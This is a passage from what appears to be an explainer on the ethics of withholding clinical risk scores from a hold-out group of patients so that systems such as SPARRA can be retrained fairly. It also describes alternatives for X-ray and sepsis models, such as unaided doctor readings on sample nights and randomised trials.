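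Asking for volunteers would be fairer to them, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained system might work badly for people who rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues also consider holding out whole hospitals or areas chosen at random. Everyone in one place would then get the same care, but that care would depend on where they live.

A health service that uses a hold-out set should at least announce it, keep it as small as the retraining allows, and change its members regularly so that nobody goes without scores for years. It should also give a score to any patient who asks, even though this makes the data slightly worse. On those terms, a hold-out set for a system like SPARRA seems acceptable, because the expected harm to each person is tiny and the same people benefit from a better system in later years.

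Other systems can often do without one. In the X-ray example, on a random sample of nights, the doctor can keep recording a reading before seeing the system's answer. This takes a little extra time, but it shows how well doctors read X-rays unaided, and every patient still gets the system's help. When experts disagree about whether a new version is better, hospitals can run an ordinary trial in equipoise by randomly assigning patients to the new version or the old one. For the sepsis model, that would give researchers a comparison without turning off anyone's alarm.
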